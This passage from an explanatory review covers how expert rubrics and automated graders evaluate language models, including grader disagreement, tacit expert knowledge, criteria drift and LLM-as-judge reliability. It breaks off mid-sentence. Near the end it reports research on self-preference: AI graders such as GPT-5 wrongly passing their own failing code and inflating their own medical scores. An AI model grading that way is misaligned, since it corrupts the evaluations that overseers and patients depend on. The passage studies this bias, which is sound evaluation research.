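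A second limit is that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. Suppose ten physicians would split 9–1 on one case and 5–5 on another. Two graders drawn at random from the ten would disagree 20% of the time on the first case and 56% of the time on the second. A disagreement between two graders therefore can't show whether the profession is divided or one grader is unusual, and many cases that look unanimous are not.

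Having so few graders also makes the causes of disagreement look weaker than they are. Missing context and the other kinds of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disputes. But suppose half of all cases had a 5% chance of a dispute and the other half had a 40% chance. Knowing which half each case was in would still explain only about 18% of the variation, because two graders may agree by chance on a contentious case. So the small percentages are not good evidence that most disagreement can't be remedied.

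### Experts who change their minds

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score the same material twice, though on a small scale and in business rather than medicine. Nine experts, three in language technology and six in the IT industry, had scored business proposals that AI systems wrote from patents, rating six qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The test sets contained 438 proposals.

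About three months later, the experts rescored some of the proposals. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have included as few as eight scores. The result is a good reason to run a larger test, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often experts change their minds.

Lin and colleagues' main experiment tested how well Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, could imitate each expert. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. With no information about the expert, the model matched 33.8% of one expert's scores but only 2.3% of another's.

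They then tried several ways of adapting the model, including model editing, which changes a few of a model's internal values to add a piece of knowledge. They gave the editing method either an expert's professional background alone or the background plus the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 percentage points, and better for only one. Adding the expert's explanations of example scores also left the predictions worse than the background alone for seven experts.

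Lin and colleagues suggest that experts' stated rules leave out much of what guides their scores. They also point out that the experts described their criteria after the original scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalisations. A third possibility is that a small model could not use long instructions added in this way. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Accuracy also varied between the qualities, from 36% for technical validity to 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to how much each quality depends on knowledge from outside the proposal. But market size depends heavily on outside knowledge, and the model did almost as well on it (34%) as on technical validity. An accuracy of 4% is also worse than random guessing would achieve on most rating scales, so the model was probably scoring innovativeness consistently too high or too low. Its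 low accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how hard innovativeness is to judge.

### Ways to reduce disagreement

The HealthBench results suggest writing clearer cases. If a patient's age affects the right advice, the case can state it. But the case then no longer tests whether a model notices what is missing and asks for it, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

Clearer criteria can also raise agreement. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their 14 tasks, with better definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The three graders were the paper's authors and had already classified the same texts, so other people might gain less from the new instructions. But strict rules can lead graders to agree on the wrong answer. Nakamura and colleagues point out that telling everyone to mark unclear texts as "no" may raise agreement while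 making the labels less valid.

Training gives graders shared conventions, as several rounds of grading and discussion did for the physicians who developed R-IDEA. Some of those conventions may never be written into the guide, so Nakamura and colleagues avoided discussion. The physicians in the German study also worked without discussion, so their κ of 0.61 better indicates how well new graders could agree using the same instructions.

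In adjudication, another expert settles disputes, which produces a single answer for every case but gives one person a lot of influence. In *ER-Reason*, two physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so the third physician's view shaped nearly half of the answer key. *MoReBench* instead picked one of the two experts' marks at random as the reference. This favours neither expert, but it makes the reference mark arbitrary for every disputed criterion.

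A majority vote of a larger panel is less arbitrary. In the German study, a physician agreed more with the majority of the others (κ of 0.71) than with a single colleague (0.61), since individual quirks tend to cancel out. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) uses the majority vote of seven physicians to decide which facts appeared in clinical summaries, and reports a κ of 0.67 for a single physician. However, a majority vote does not distinguish a 4–3 split from a unanimous verdict.

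The Delphi method tries to bring experts closer to agreement before anyone counts votes. They answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers, usually over two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior colleague to dominate. But the process is slow, and an expert may move towards the group because of a good argument or just to avoid being the outlier. If the organisers publish only the final round, readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed at first.

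Another approach is to keep only criteria that several experts endorse. HealthBench's 34 shared criteria came from a similar process, and physicians still disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. This approach also removes criteria that a minority of specialists consider essential. The remaining criteria may be mostly general advice that any competent doctor would accept, which is a poor test of expert reasoning.

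### Keeping the spread of views

All of these methods produce a single answer. The script concordance test preserves disagreement among its panel members by giving partial credit for each answer they chose. Borgohain and Mariathas want benchmarks to keep every expert's marks as well, so that readers can distinguish a model that was wrong from one that agreed with a minority of the experts. Lin and colleagues recommend that automated evaluators represent a range of expert views instead of copying one expert.

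Reporting a range is a simple way to show how much a result depends on disputed cases. Nakamura and colleagues calculate the result twice, counting every ambiguous item first as "no" and then as "yes". For HealthBench's shared criteria, physicians agreed that responses met the criterion in 66% of cases and disagreed in another 22%. This gives a range of about 66% to 88% if every case is treated as having two graders. The usual average, 77%, doesn't show this spread.

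With a range that wide, a hospital often can't tell which of two models is better, but it still has to choose one. Keeping every view also preserves the mistaken ones. In one of the MYCIN cases, two of the eight judges rejected the tuberculosis drugs the program recommended. If this was the patient who turned out to have tuberculosis, a scoring key that gave their view partial credit would have rewarded a dangerous omission. Someone therefore needs to check minority views against the evidence, especially when the patient's outcome is known.

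Measuring the spread also takes many judgements per case. If ten physicians had judged each case instead of about two, HealthBench's 60,896 judgements would have covered only about 6,000 cases.

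## What skilled practitioners know but do not write down

A rubric can fail even with only one expert, because that expert may judge responses partly by qualities missing from the criteria. This may explain why Lin and colleagues found that a model became worse at predicting seven of nine experts' scores after learning the experts' stated criteria. Better questioning might bring out the missing knowledge, or some of it might be impossible to put into words.

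### Unsaid or unsayable

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. His first example was that people can pick a friend's face out of a huge crowd but usually can't say which features they recognise it by. He also noted that police could recover some of this knowledge by showing a witness many pictures of noses and mouths and asking which ones matched, since the witness could recognise a nose without being able to describe it.

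In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at a speed set by an instructor, while an expert changes gear without consulting any rule. They argued that an expert who is asked for rules will give the ones beginners learn, which the expert no longer uses. If they are right, a specialist who writes a rubric may describe a competent trainee rather than an expert.

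The psychologists Gobet and Chassy (2009) disputed this account in *Expertise and Intuition*, objecting that there is little evidence for separate stages and that experts also solve problems by slow analysis. The second objection matters for rubrics because test cases are often hard enough to make an expert stop and think, and people can report deliberate thinking more easily than intuition.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), separated kinds of tacit knowledge that earlier writers had run together:

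| Collins's term | Why people don't state it | Example | Would better questions help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relational | They keep it secret, assume everyone knows it or haven't noticed that it matters | An unpublished detail of how to build a laser | Yes, in principle |
| Somatic | It depends on the body, and a description doesn't give anyone the skill | Balancing on a bicycle | Only partly |
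| Collective | It belongs to a community, whose practices keep changing | Cycling in city traffic | No, because people learn it by taking part |

The laser example comes from Collins's research in the 1970s. He found no laboratory that had built a working laser of a certain type from published articles alone. Successful teams had been in contact with people who already had one. One electrical lead had to be short, but some early builders didn't know this and got it right only because they copied a layout that worked. The requirement was easy to write down once someone had noticed it.

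Knowledge that seems impossible to put into words may therefore just not have been written down. For example, professionals traditionally learned to sex day-old chicks through long practice. With an expert's help, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, identified which small structure to look at and how its shape differs between males and females. People with no experience classified 60.5% of photographs correctly. After reading brief instructions, they classified 84% correctly, about as well as a group of professionals. Photographs are easier to classify than live chicks on a production line, so the instructions didn't replace the whole skill, but they captured much more of it than its reputation would suggest.

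Of the three kinds of unwritten knowledge, bodily skill hardly matters for a rubric that scores a written response, but the other two do. A lawyer may forget to mention that a local court expects a particular form, which a colleague could point out. How much risk a profession will accept is harder to specify because it varies between places and changes over time, so a rubric records at best one version of it.

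### What experts leave out when they explain

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for finding the knowledge and decisions behind skilled work. The interviewer takes an expert through a task and keeps asking what they noticed, what else they considered and how they chose.

Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) measured how much experts leave out when they teach in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*. They filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, and interviewed surgeons to compile a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the teachers left out 71% of the clinical knowledge steps, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. When the same experts later described the procedure in an interview, they covered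 44% of the list without prompting and 66% with prompting.

The omitted decisions are the most worrying for anyone writing a rubric for reasoning. A teacher might say "make the incision" without explaining how to judge whether the patient needs one. But the study involved only three teachers, who may have left things out to save time. The reference list also came from interviews, so it contains only what at least one surgeon could put into words. A second expert could therefore often have supplied the third that an expert still left out after prompting. If every surgeon performs a step but none can describe it, the study would not have counted it as an omission.

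Learners benefit from what these interviews bring out. *Cognitive Task Analysis–Based Training* (Tofel-Grehl and Feldon, 2013) pooled studies of training and found that learners whose teaching drew on cognitive task analysis did better by about 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect.

The builders of expert systems had run into the same difficulty on a larger scale. These programs, such as MYCIN, applied rules that engineers had worked out through long interviews with specialists. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck. By 1982, INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine, had taken about 15 person-years of work and covered about 500 diseases.

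In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), Michalski and Chilausky compared two ways of obtaining rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. One set of rules came from interviews with a plant pathologist. A program derived the other set from several hundred plants with known diagnoses. On new plants, the pathologist's rules ranked the correct disease first 71.8% of the time, and the program's rules did so 97.6% of the time. Part of the gap may come from translating the pathologist's knowledge into a formal notation. Still, the diagnosed examples evidently contained information that did not come out in the interviews.

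Lin and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their results suggest the same thing. Showing their model a few proposals with an expert's scores improved its predictions for all nine experts, raising average accuracy from about 16% to 27%, whereas the stated criteria had mostly made predictions worse. The two tests adapted the model in different ways, though, and the scored examples may only have taught it whether an expert tends to give high or low marks.

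Written rules can still be useful. The judges who compared MYCIN with human prescribers preferred MYCIN's advice, so interviewing experts patiently can capture enough of their knowledge for good performance in a narrow field. These interviews take much longer than asking a specialist to list what a good answer should contain.

### Checklists against overall ratings

Medical schools have tested whether checklists capture what examiners recognise as skill. In an objective structured clinical examination, candidates move between stations where they examine an actor playing a patient or carry out a procedure. An examiner can mark a checklist of specific actions or give overall ratings of qualities such as organisation. If checklists miss part of the skill, the two methods should give different candidates the top scores.

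In *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales*, Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) had expert examiners use both a checklist and an overall rating to score surgical trainees in Toronto on technical tasks at a series of stations. The overall ratings were more consistent from one station to the next and better at separating trainees by experience. Adding a checklist did not make the overall ratings any more reliable or valid.

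For *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (1999), Hodges, Regehr and colleagues tested 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 residents in family medicine and 14 practising family physicians. Each conducted two 15-minute interviews with actors. The physicians got the best overall ratings but the worst checklist scores, and both differences were statistically significant.

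This is probably because students ask every question on the list, whereas an experienced doctor asks a few good ones and follows up the answers. However, the physicians' diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly from the students', either two minutes into the interview or at the end. So the checklists didn't capture what examiners saw as expertise, but it's less clear that this expertise would have changed the outcome for these patients. The study was also small, with 42 people and two interviews each.

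Later evidence is kinder to checklists. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015) found 45 studies that had used both methods to assess health professionals in simulations, nearly half of them of surgery. *A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists Versus Global Rating Scales in Simulation-Based Assessment* gives these pooled reliabilities, where 1 is perfect:

| Type of consistency | Overall ratings | Checklists |
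| --- | --- | --- |
| Between graders | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Between items on the form | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Between stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Graders agreed with each other about equally well whether they used checklists or overall ratings. Scores from the two methods correlated at 0.76, so they shared about 58% of their variation (0.76²), and the evidence that they distinguished experienced from inexperienced people was usually similar. Overall ratings were more consistent across stations, but their very high consistency between items may partly be a halo effect, in which a good impression raises every rating. Ilgen and colleagues concluded that overall ratings may capture subtler elements of expertise, and that checklists had done better than earlier work suggested.

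Checklists also show failing candidates what they missed and give an examiner who dislikes someone's manner less room to mark them down. A better choice of items can reduce the problem that Hodges and colleagues found. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) had clinicians keep only the items that help distinguish between possible diagnoses, and the evidence favoured these shorter lists.

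A language model can easily be even more thorough than a student, so a checklist may score it too highly, as R-IDEA may have done with o1-preview.

### Criteria that appear during grading

Experts can discover a criterion by grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They observed nine people who worked with language models using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades and looks for automated checks that match the grades. The participants judged how well a model had extracted names and other entities from tweets.

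Drift took two forms. Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Five of the nine did both. One participant had to rethink whether hashtags counted, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others began by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most of them were.

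People could also agree on a criterion but mean different things by it. Everyone wanted an output without hashtags, but one person meant that "#Nike" should produce no entity, and another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same automated check, which looked for the hashtag character and suited only one of them. The nine participants gave an average rating of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked whether the checks matched their grades.

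Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. The researchers compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as common mistakes turn up, and to courts refining the law as new cases arrive. The study's participants were software practitioners working on one small task adapted from a real application, so a cardiologist's standards might be more stable.

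Later studies found similar changes but complicated the explanation. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), users of a tool called EvalAssist often made their criteria more specific, for example by defining "inclusive" for a task about emails. Others broadened theirs to allow for more cultural practices. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts and lay users refined and added criteria after reviewing outputs, but some themes from their earlier criteria became less common, perhaps because concrete examples narrowed their attention. The paper raises the question of how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs.

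The distinction matters because a changed criterion can be better or just more lenient. A physician who notices that a response gives a drug dose without checking the patient's kidney function has found a real omission. But after reading 20 responses that all skip this check, the same physician may stop expecting any better, as the two participants did with proper nouns. One precaution is to draft the criteria before seeing any output, revise them using responses from several models and some doctors, and then apply them unchanged to responses nobody has read. If a criterion changes later, the earlier responses need to be marked again.

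### Ways to reach unstated judgement

In thinking aloud, the oldest of the common methods, an expert works on a case and says whatever comes to mind, which leaves less chance to tidy up the reasoning afterwards. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, while asking people to explain their thoughts tended to improve it. A rubric writer should therefore let the expert talk and save the questions for later. The method still misses whatever the expert does too quickly or automatically to notice, which is the knowledge that Polanyi and the Dreyfus brothers had in mind.

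Contrasting a better and a worse response gives the expert something to recognise, much like the police pictures. Take the woman with a suspected clot in her lungs and the rubric that gave 10 points for an urgent scan, 5 for citing her swollen calf, 3 for explaining why pneumonia is less likely and 2 for mentioning the knee replacement. Suppose three invented responses all do these things and none recommends the clot-dissolving drug, so each scores 20 out of 20. They differ only in what they add:

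| Response adds | Existing rubric | First new criterion: "says what to do if the scan is delayed" | Revised criterion: "recommends an anticoagulant if the scan is delayed, unless her bleeding risk is high" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: nothing | 20/20 | Not met | Not met |
| B: "If the scan is delayed, start an anticoagulant now unless her bleeding risk is high." | 20/20 | Met | Met |
| C: "If the scan is delayed, give no treatment until the result is back." | 20/20 | Met | Not met |

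A physician compares A with B and prefers B. At first she can say only that it feels safer. When the interviewer asks which words make it safer, she points to the delay, which leads to the first new criterion. Then she reads C, which meets that criterion, but she thinks it is the worst of the three. Her objection leads to a revised criterion that requires an anticoagulant (a drug that stops clots from growing). Because B and C differ from A by only one sentence, she is unlikely to have been reacting to something else, such as tone.

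Comparing responses can't reveal a point that none of them raises. If no response mentions the patient's kidney function, which can affect the choice of drug, the comparison will miss it. Comparing responses by people with different specialties would help, since models trained on similar text may leave out similar things. Even then, two independent lists rarely match, as Zhu and Lazar found when they compared models' considerations with philosophers'.

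Comparisons can also help set weights. The rubric gives equal scores to a response that only recommends the scan and a response that meets every criterion except the scan. If the physician prefers the first, the scan must be worth more than the other three criteria together. But if she also prefers a response that meets only the calf and pneumonia criteria to the one that only recommends the scan, no positive weights can reproduce both choices. Either she has been inconsistent or her judgement isn't a weighted sum.

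*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests this approach with 80 people who had rated pairs of responses on several qualities and said which response they preferred overall. It uses up to eight early choices from each person to narrow down the weights that could explain that person's preferences. It includes only pairs in which each response was better at something, because a response that is better at everything should win under any positive weights. The paper concludes that these choices can narrow the weights and identify people whose judgements don't fit any weighted sum of their ratings, but that the resulting weights still need checking against further verdicts.

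### Letting a model find the criteria

Interviewing experts about pairs of responses is slow, so *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead. The model receives an existing rubric and two responses, lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria. A second step merges duplicates, usually leaving about eight new criteria from eight pairs of responses to a question.

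Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for saying that the gas turns limewater milky. Two responses earn the points, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility. The researchers treat the first addition as a desirable quality that the rubric overlooked.

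Sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded this claim would reward a mistake. The method can miss such mistakes when no expert takes part. A model can notice that two responses differ, but someone who knows chemistry has to decide which difference is an improvement.

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method mainly by using its criteria to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. For comparison, they also used criteria drawn from one response at a time. On AlpacaEval, a general benchmark, evaluators preferred the trained model's responses to a reference model's 54% to 55% of the time with criteria from pairs of responses, 48% with criteria from single responses and 46% with the human rubrics alone. But after a correction for length, the lead of pairs over single responses shrank from 6 or 7 points to 1 or 2. On unseen expert-written rubrics, the lead was less than a point.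 Comparing responses seems to help, but by less than the first figures suggest.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a formal account of what an incomplete rubric costs:

true quality = points from criteria in the rubric + points from criteria missing from it

A score based on the rubric can be wrong by at most the total weight of the missing criteria, so each correctly added criterion reduces the possible error. A similar limit can be derived for the error in training. Both limits hold only if an expert's judgement is a sum of separate points. The Dreyfus brothers would deny that it is, and their objection has some force even without their theory of intuition. For example, a treatment plan may contain five steps that are each sensible but don't make sense together. A rubric can include a criterion for how the steps fit together, but the person writing it must first know which combinations go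 wrong.

Another source of criteria is the comments experts leave in the margins of documents in their everyday work. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a model tries to infer criteria from these comments, then uses them to write comments of its own. If its comments drift from the expert's concern, the model is instructed to sharpen the existing criteria before adding new ones. Marginal comments are useful because experts make them while reacting to real work, but they leave gaps because people tend to comment on problems and pass over what is done well.

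### Blind comparison by professionals

A more radical solution is to stop asking experts for criteria. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, covers work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and financial analysis. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work, along with the documents or other files they had produced. For 220 of the tasks, others in the same occupation ranked unlabelled human and model versions and explained their choices. The main score is how often they judged the model's version at least as good as the professional's.

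Graders can therefore reward a quality that nobody could have listed in advance, but they can also disagree about it. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, which would give a κ of 0.42 if there were only two verdicts and each were equally likely. Allowing ties would make κ higher. PRBench's experts had a κ of 0.59 when marking criteria on different tasks, so overall comparison was not obviously more reliable.

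Grading by comparison is also slow. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and each model needed nine per task because three people graded each of three versions of its work. That makes 1,980 comparisons for one model on 220 tasks, though a grader who ranked several versions together would have saved some time.

The anonymity was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes, so some graders may have guessed which model wrote a document. Appearance also affected the grades. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, winning or tying 47.6% of the time, and stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. The overall result doesn't show whether the more attractive or the more accurate document would have served a client better.

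Akyürek and colleagues make a broader version of this complaint about preference rankings, which they call coarse and hard to interpret. Patwardhan and colleagues partly answer it by grouping the graders' written reasons. They found, for example, that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. But those reasons are still experts' explanations of their own judgements, so they carry the same risk of leaving something out.

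*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings of models from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy on tasks with known answers. That makes it less likely that comparisons mainly reward polished style. The finding can't rule this out for a legal strategy or a treatment plan with no agreed answer, and a ranking of models can be right even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

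GDPval depends on its graders' tacit knowledge, but its tasks require little of it from the models. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, and they put the full context in the prompt. At work, a professional often has to figure out what the client needs before starting. The models did worse when the researchers gave them less context.

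Scores have risen a great deal since the first results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons in April. By July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed a different measure, GDPval-AA, in which models compete with one another. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

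GPT-5.6 Sol's rating was 1,748 and GPT-5.5's was 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, that 254-point gap means judges would prefer Sol about 81% of the time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version takes its fixed point from a DeepSeek model, so the ratings no longer show how either model compares with a professional. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report, so it is hard to say how far the newest systems have moved beyond the 84.9%.

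A comparison also can't show whether both versions are unacceptable. If two plans for the woman with the suspected clot both leave out the scan, one of them still wins. AA-Briefcase, another benchmark from Artificial Analysis, handles this by combining pass-or-fail criteria with pairwise comparisons. The criteria check whether a model followed the instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions, while the comparisons decide which of two reports has the more rigorous analysis and the more professional presentation. For a medical case, the scan would be one of the criteria, and physicians could compare the plans to judge which is better thought out.

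## Language models as graders

Experts rarely have time to mark every response. PRBench has 19,356 criteria, and Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models three times each, which required about 1.16 million verdicts. At a minute per verdict, one expert would have to work full-time for roughly ten years. Like most large rubric projects, PRBench therefore uses a language model as the grader.

### How an automated grader works

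The grader usually receives the case, the response and one criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) includes a typical set of instructions, under which the grader must answer "true" only if the response satisfies every part of the criterion, and must return only the verdict. In the paper's tests on HealthBench, the grader did not see the criterion's weight. Ordinary software then adds up the points.

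Some criteria only require the grader to check whether a response contains specific content. In one PRBench case, a response loses points if it meets the criterion "The response discusses IRC Section 355", which refers to a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the case. The grader only has to check whether the response discusses Section 355, because the expert who wrote the criterion has already decided that the section is irrelevant.

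Other criteria need expertise to apply. In the obstetric case by Ismail and colleagues, a response has to state that labetalol is a relative contraindication in asthma. Consider two invented responses:

- "I would avoid labetalol, but we could use it with close monitoring if the alternatives fail."
- "Doctors use labetalol relatively often in pre-eclampsia, but her asthma is a contraindication."

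A doctor would see that the response about close monitoring describes a relative contraindication without using the term. The other response contains almost the right words but rules the drug out.

Graders can be much better at some criteria than others. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested a majority vote of three models on responses to users who showed signs of psychosis. The vote agreed well with the human consensus overall (κ = 0.74), but κ was 0.97 for whether the response failed to refer the user to help and only 0.34 for whether it embellished what the user had said. Identifying embellishment probably takes more judgement than looking for a referral, which is easy.

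### Checking a grader against experts

To choose a grader for PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models mark the same responses to 101 tasks. The table shows each model's average agreement with the two experts and the experts' agreement with each other. Macro F1 weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally.

| Grader | κ | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
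| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 scores slightly higher than the experts on κ and slightly lower on macro F1, so the two seem roughly tied. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini, which did almost as well and cost less.

Ismail and colleagues report what looks like far better agreement. Their three automated graders agreed with the clinicians on 92.8%, 93.7% and 94.6% of 552 verdicts. These raw percentages include agreement by chance. The clinicians marked about 38% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked criteria as met at random at the same rate would agree with them about 53% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement gives a κ of roughly 0.85 to 0.88.

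That estimate is still well above PRBench's 0.605, so chance explains only part of the difference. The clinicians' marking process probably explains more. They reconsidered any mark that at least two of the graders disputed, which tends to raise agreement, and PRBench had no such step. The responses also differed. Those in the obstetric case failed nearly every criterion, and graders may agree more easily on such clear failures. Ismail and colleagues warn that their percentages are not directly comparable with HealthBench's macro F1, and they don't consider their graders a replacement for experts.

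### Correlation and agreement

A grader needs less medical knowledge if it has an expert's reasoning to compare with. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* presents MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 questions in ten areas of medicine, each with a step-by-step expert rationale. An automated grader checks a model's reasoning against these rationales. Its scores correlated with experts' scores at up to 0.87, and it took 1.4% of the time that expert grading took.

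A high correlation means that the grader gives higher scores to the responses that experts score higher, but the scores themselves can still differ. Suppose experts give four responses 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, while a grader gives them 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but with a pass mark of 70%, the experts would pass one response and the grader would pass three.

An expert and a grader can give a response the same score while crediting different steps. Suppose a rationale has ten steps, and the expert gives the response credit for steps 1 to 7 while the grader credits steps 4 to 10. Both scores are 70%, but the expert and the grader agree on only four of the ten steps. Jiang and colleagues therefore call the MedThink-Bench result promising rather than settled.

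A grader's mistakes do less harm if they cancel out when scores are averaged to compare models. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, found that its grader's overall scores for three models were within about 1.3 points of the experts' scores, although many individual verdicts differed. Averaging doesn't help a doctor who wants to know whether one particular response is safe.

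### Yes/no questions instead of scales

Much of the evidence for "met or not met" grading comes from *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). *CheckEval* replaced ratings of broad qualities, such as fluency, with lists of yes/no questions, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" People chose the aspects to cover and wrote the first questions, and GPT-4o then added more questions and filtered them. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

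With 12 models as graders, the yes/no questions raised agreement between graders by an average of 0.45. Jiang and colleagues describe this as raw agreement, but Lee and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha and a multi-grader version of κ, which both correct for chance. The size of the gain depends on the measure. For all 12 graders on dialogue, alpha rose from 0.06 to 0.45, but κ only from 0.34 to 0.45.

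When models agreed more with each other, they did not always agree much more with people. On summaries, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. A few models did worse on dialogue when they used the yes/no questions. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists do not always improve grading, and that even the unhelpful questions often overlapped with ones people had written.

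Lee and colleagues tested only short summaries and dialogue. They point out that a yes/no answer doesn't suit a longer text whose first half is clear and second half is confused. A treatment plan or legal memo can easily be this uneven, so its rubric needs criteria narrow enough to apply to one part at a time.

### An audit of 21 graders

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models, which compared pairs of responses instead of applying criteria. On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons, every model's raw agreement with people exceeded its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, by 33 to 41 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a κ of 0.51. The average gaps on the other two test sets were about 24 and 10 points.

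Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they estimate at about one-third on MT-Bench. But correcting for chance alone would give Gemini a κ of (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.77. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while κ appears to include them. Other studies' raw figures therefore can't simply be lowered by the same 33 to 41 points. In the rough calculation for the five medical cases, the gap was only 6 to 8 points.

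*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits κ because it can be misleadingly low when one verdict dominates. Publishing how often the grader and the expert gave each combination of verdicts would let readers calculate whichever agreement measure they prefer.

In the audit, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, which tests whether a grader can identify the objectively correct response. A grader that predicts people's preferences well may therefore be poor at spotting errors.

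Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct either. Norman and colleagues showed 16 of the models the same pairs several times and in both orders. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about 0.99 out of 1 for repeating their verdicts, yet clearly favoured responses in a particular position. A grader that sees one response at a time can't have this bias in the same form, but it could be just as consistent in wrongly accepting "BNP is 680, so the patient is still overloaded" as a correct use of the blood test.

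### Graders that favour their own responses

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to overrate its own responses, or those of related models. To measure it, Pombal and colleagues used code that software could test. They counted how often the grader said that code had passed a test when it had failed. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. Errors in its own code might have been harder to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups of code sorted by grading difficulty.

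On HealthBench, GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4 points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models, and the small Gemma 3 4B raised its own by nearly 11. Two Llama models showed no such preference. These figures are less certain than those for code because the reference grades came from a majority vote of five models, not from doctors. Criteria with negative weights and those about emergency referrals were especially prone to self-preference. On the referral criteria, a wrong "met" could hide a dangerous omission.

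Using several models as a panel reduced self-preference in a separate test of instruction-following, but did not remove it. ProfBench takes a cheaper approach, which is to choose a single grader that treats different developers' models alike. Experts first marked responses from OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1. For each of these models, Wang and colleagues then calculated:

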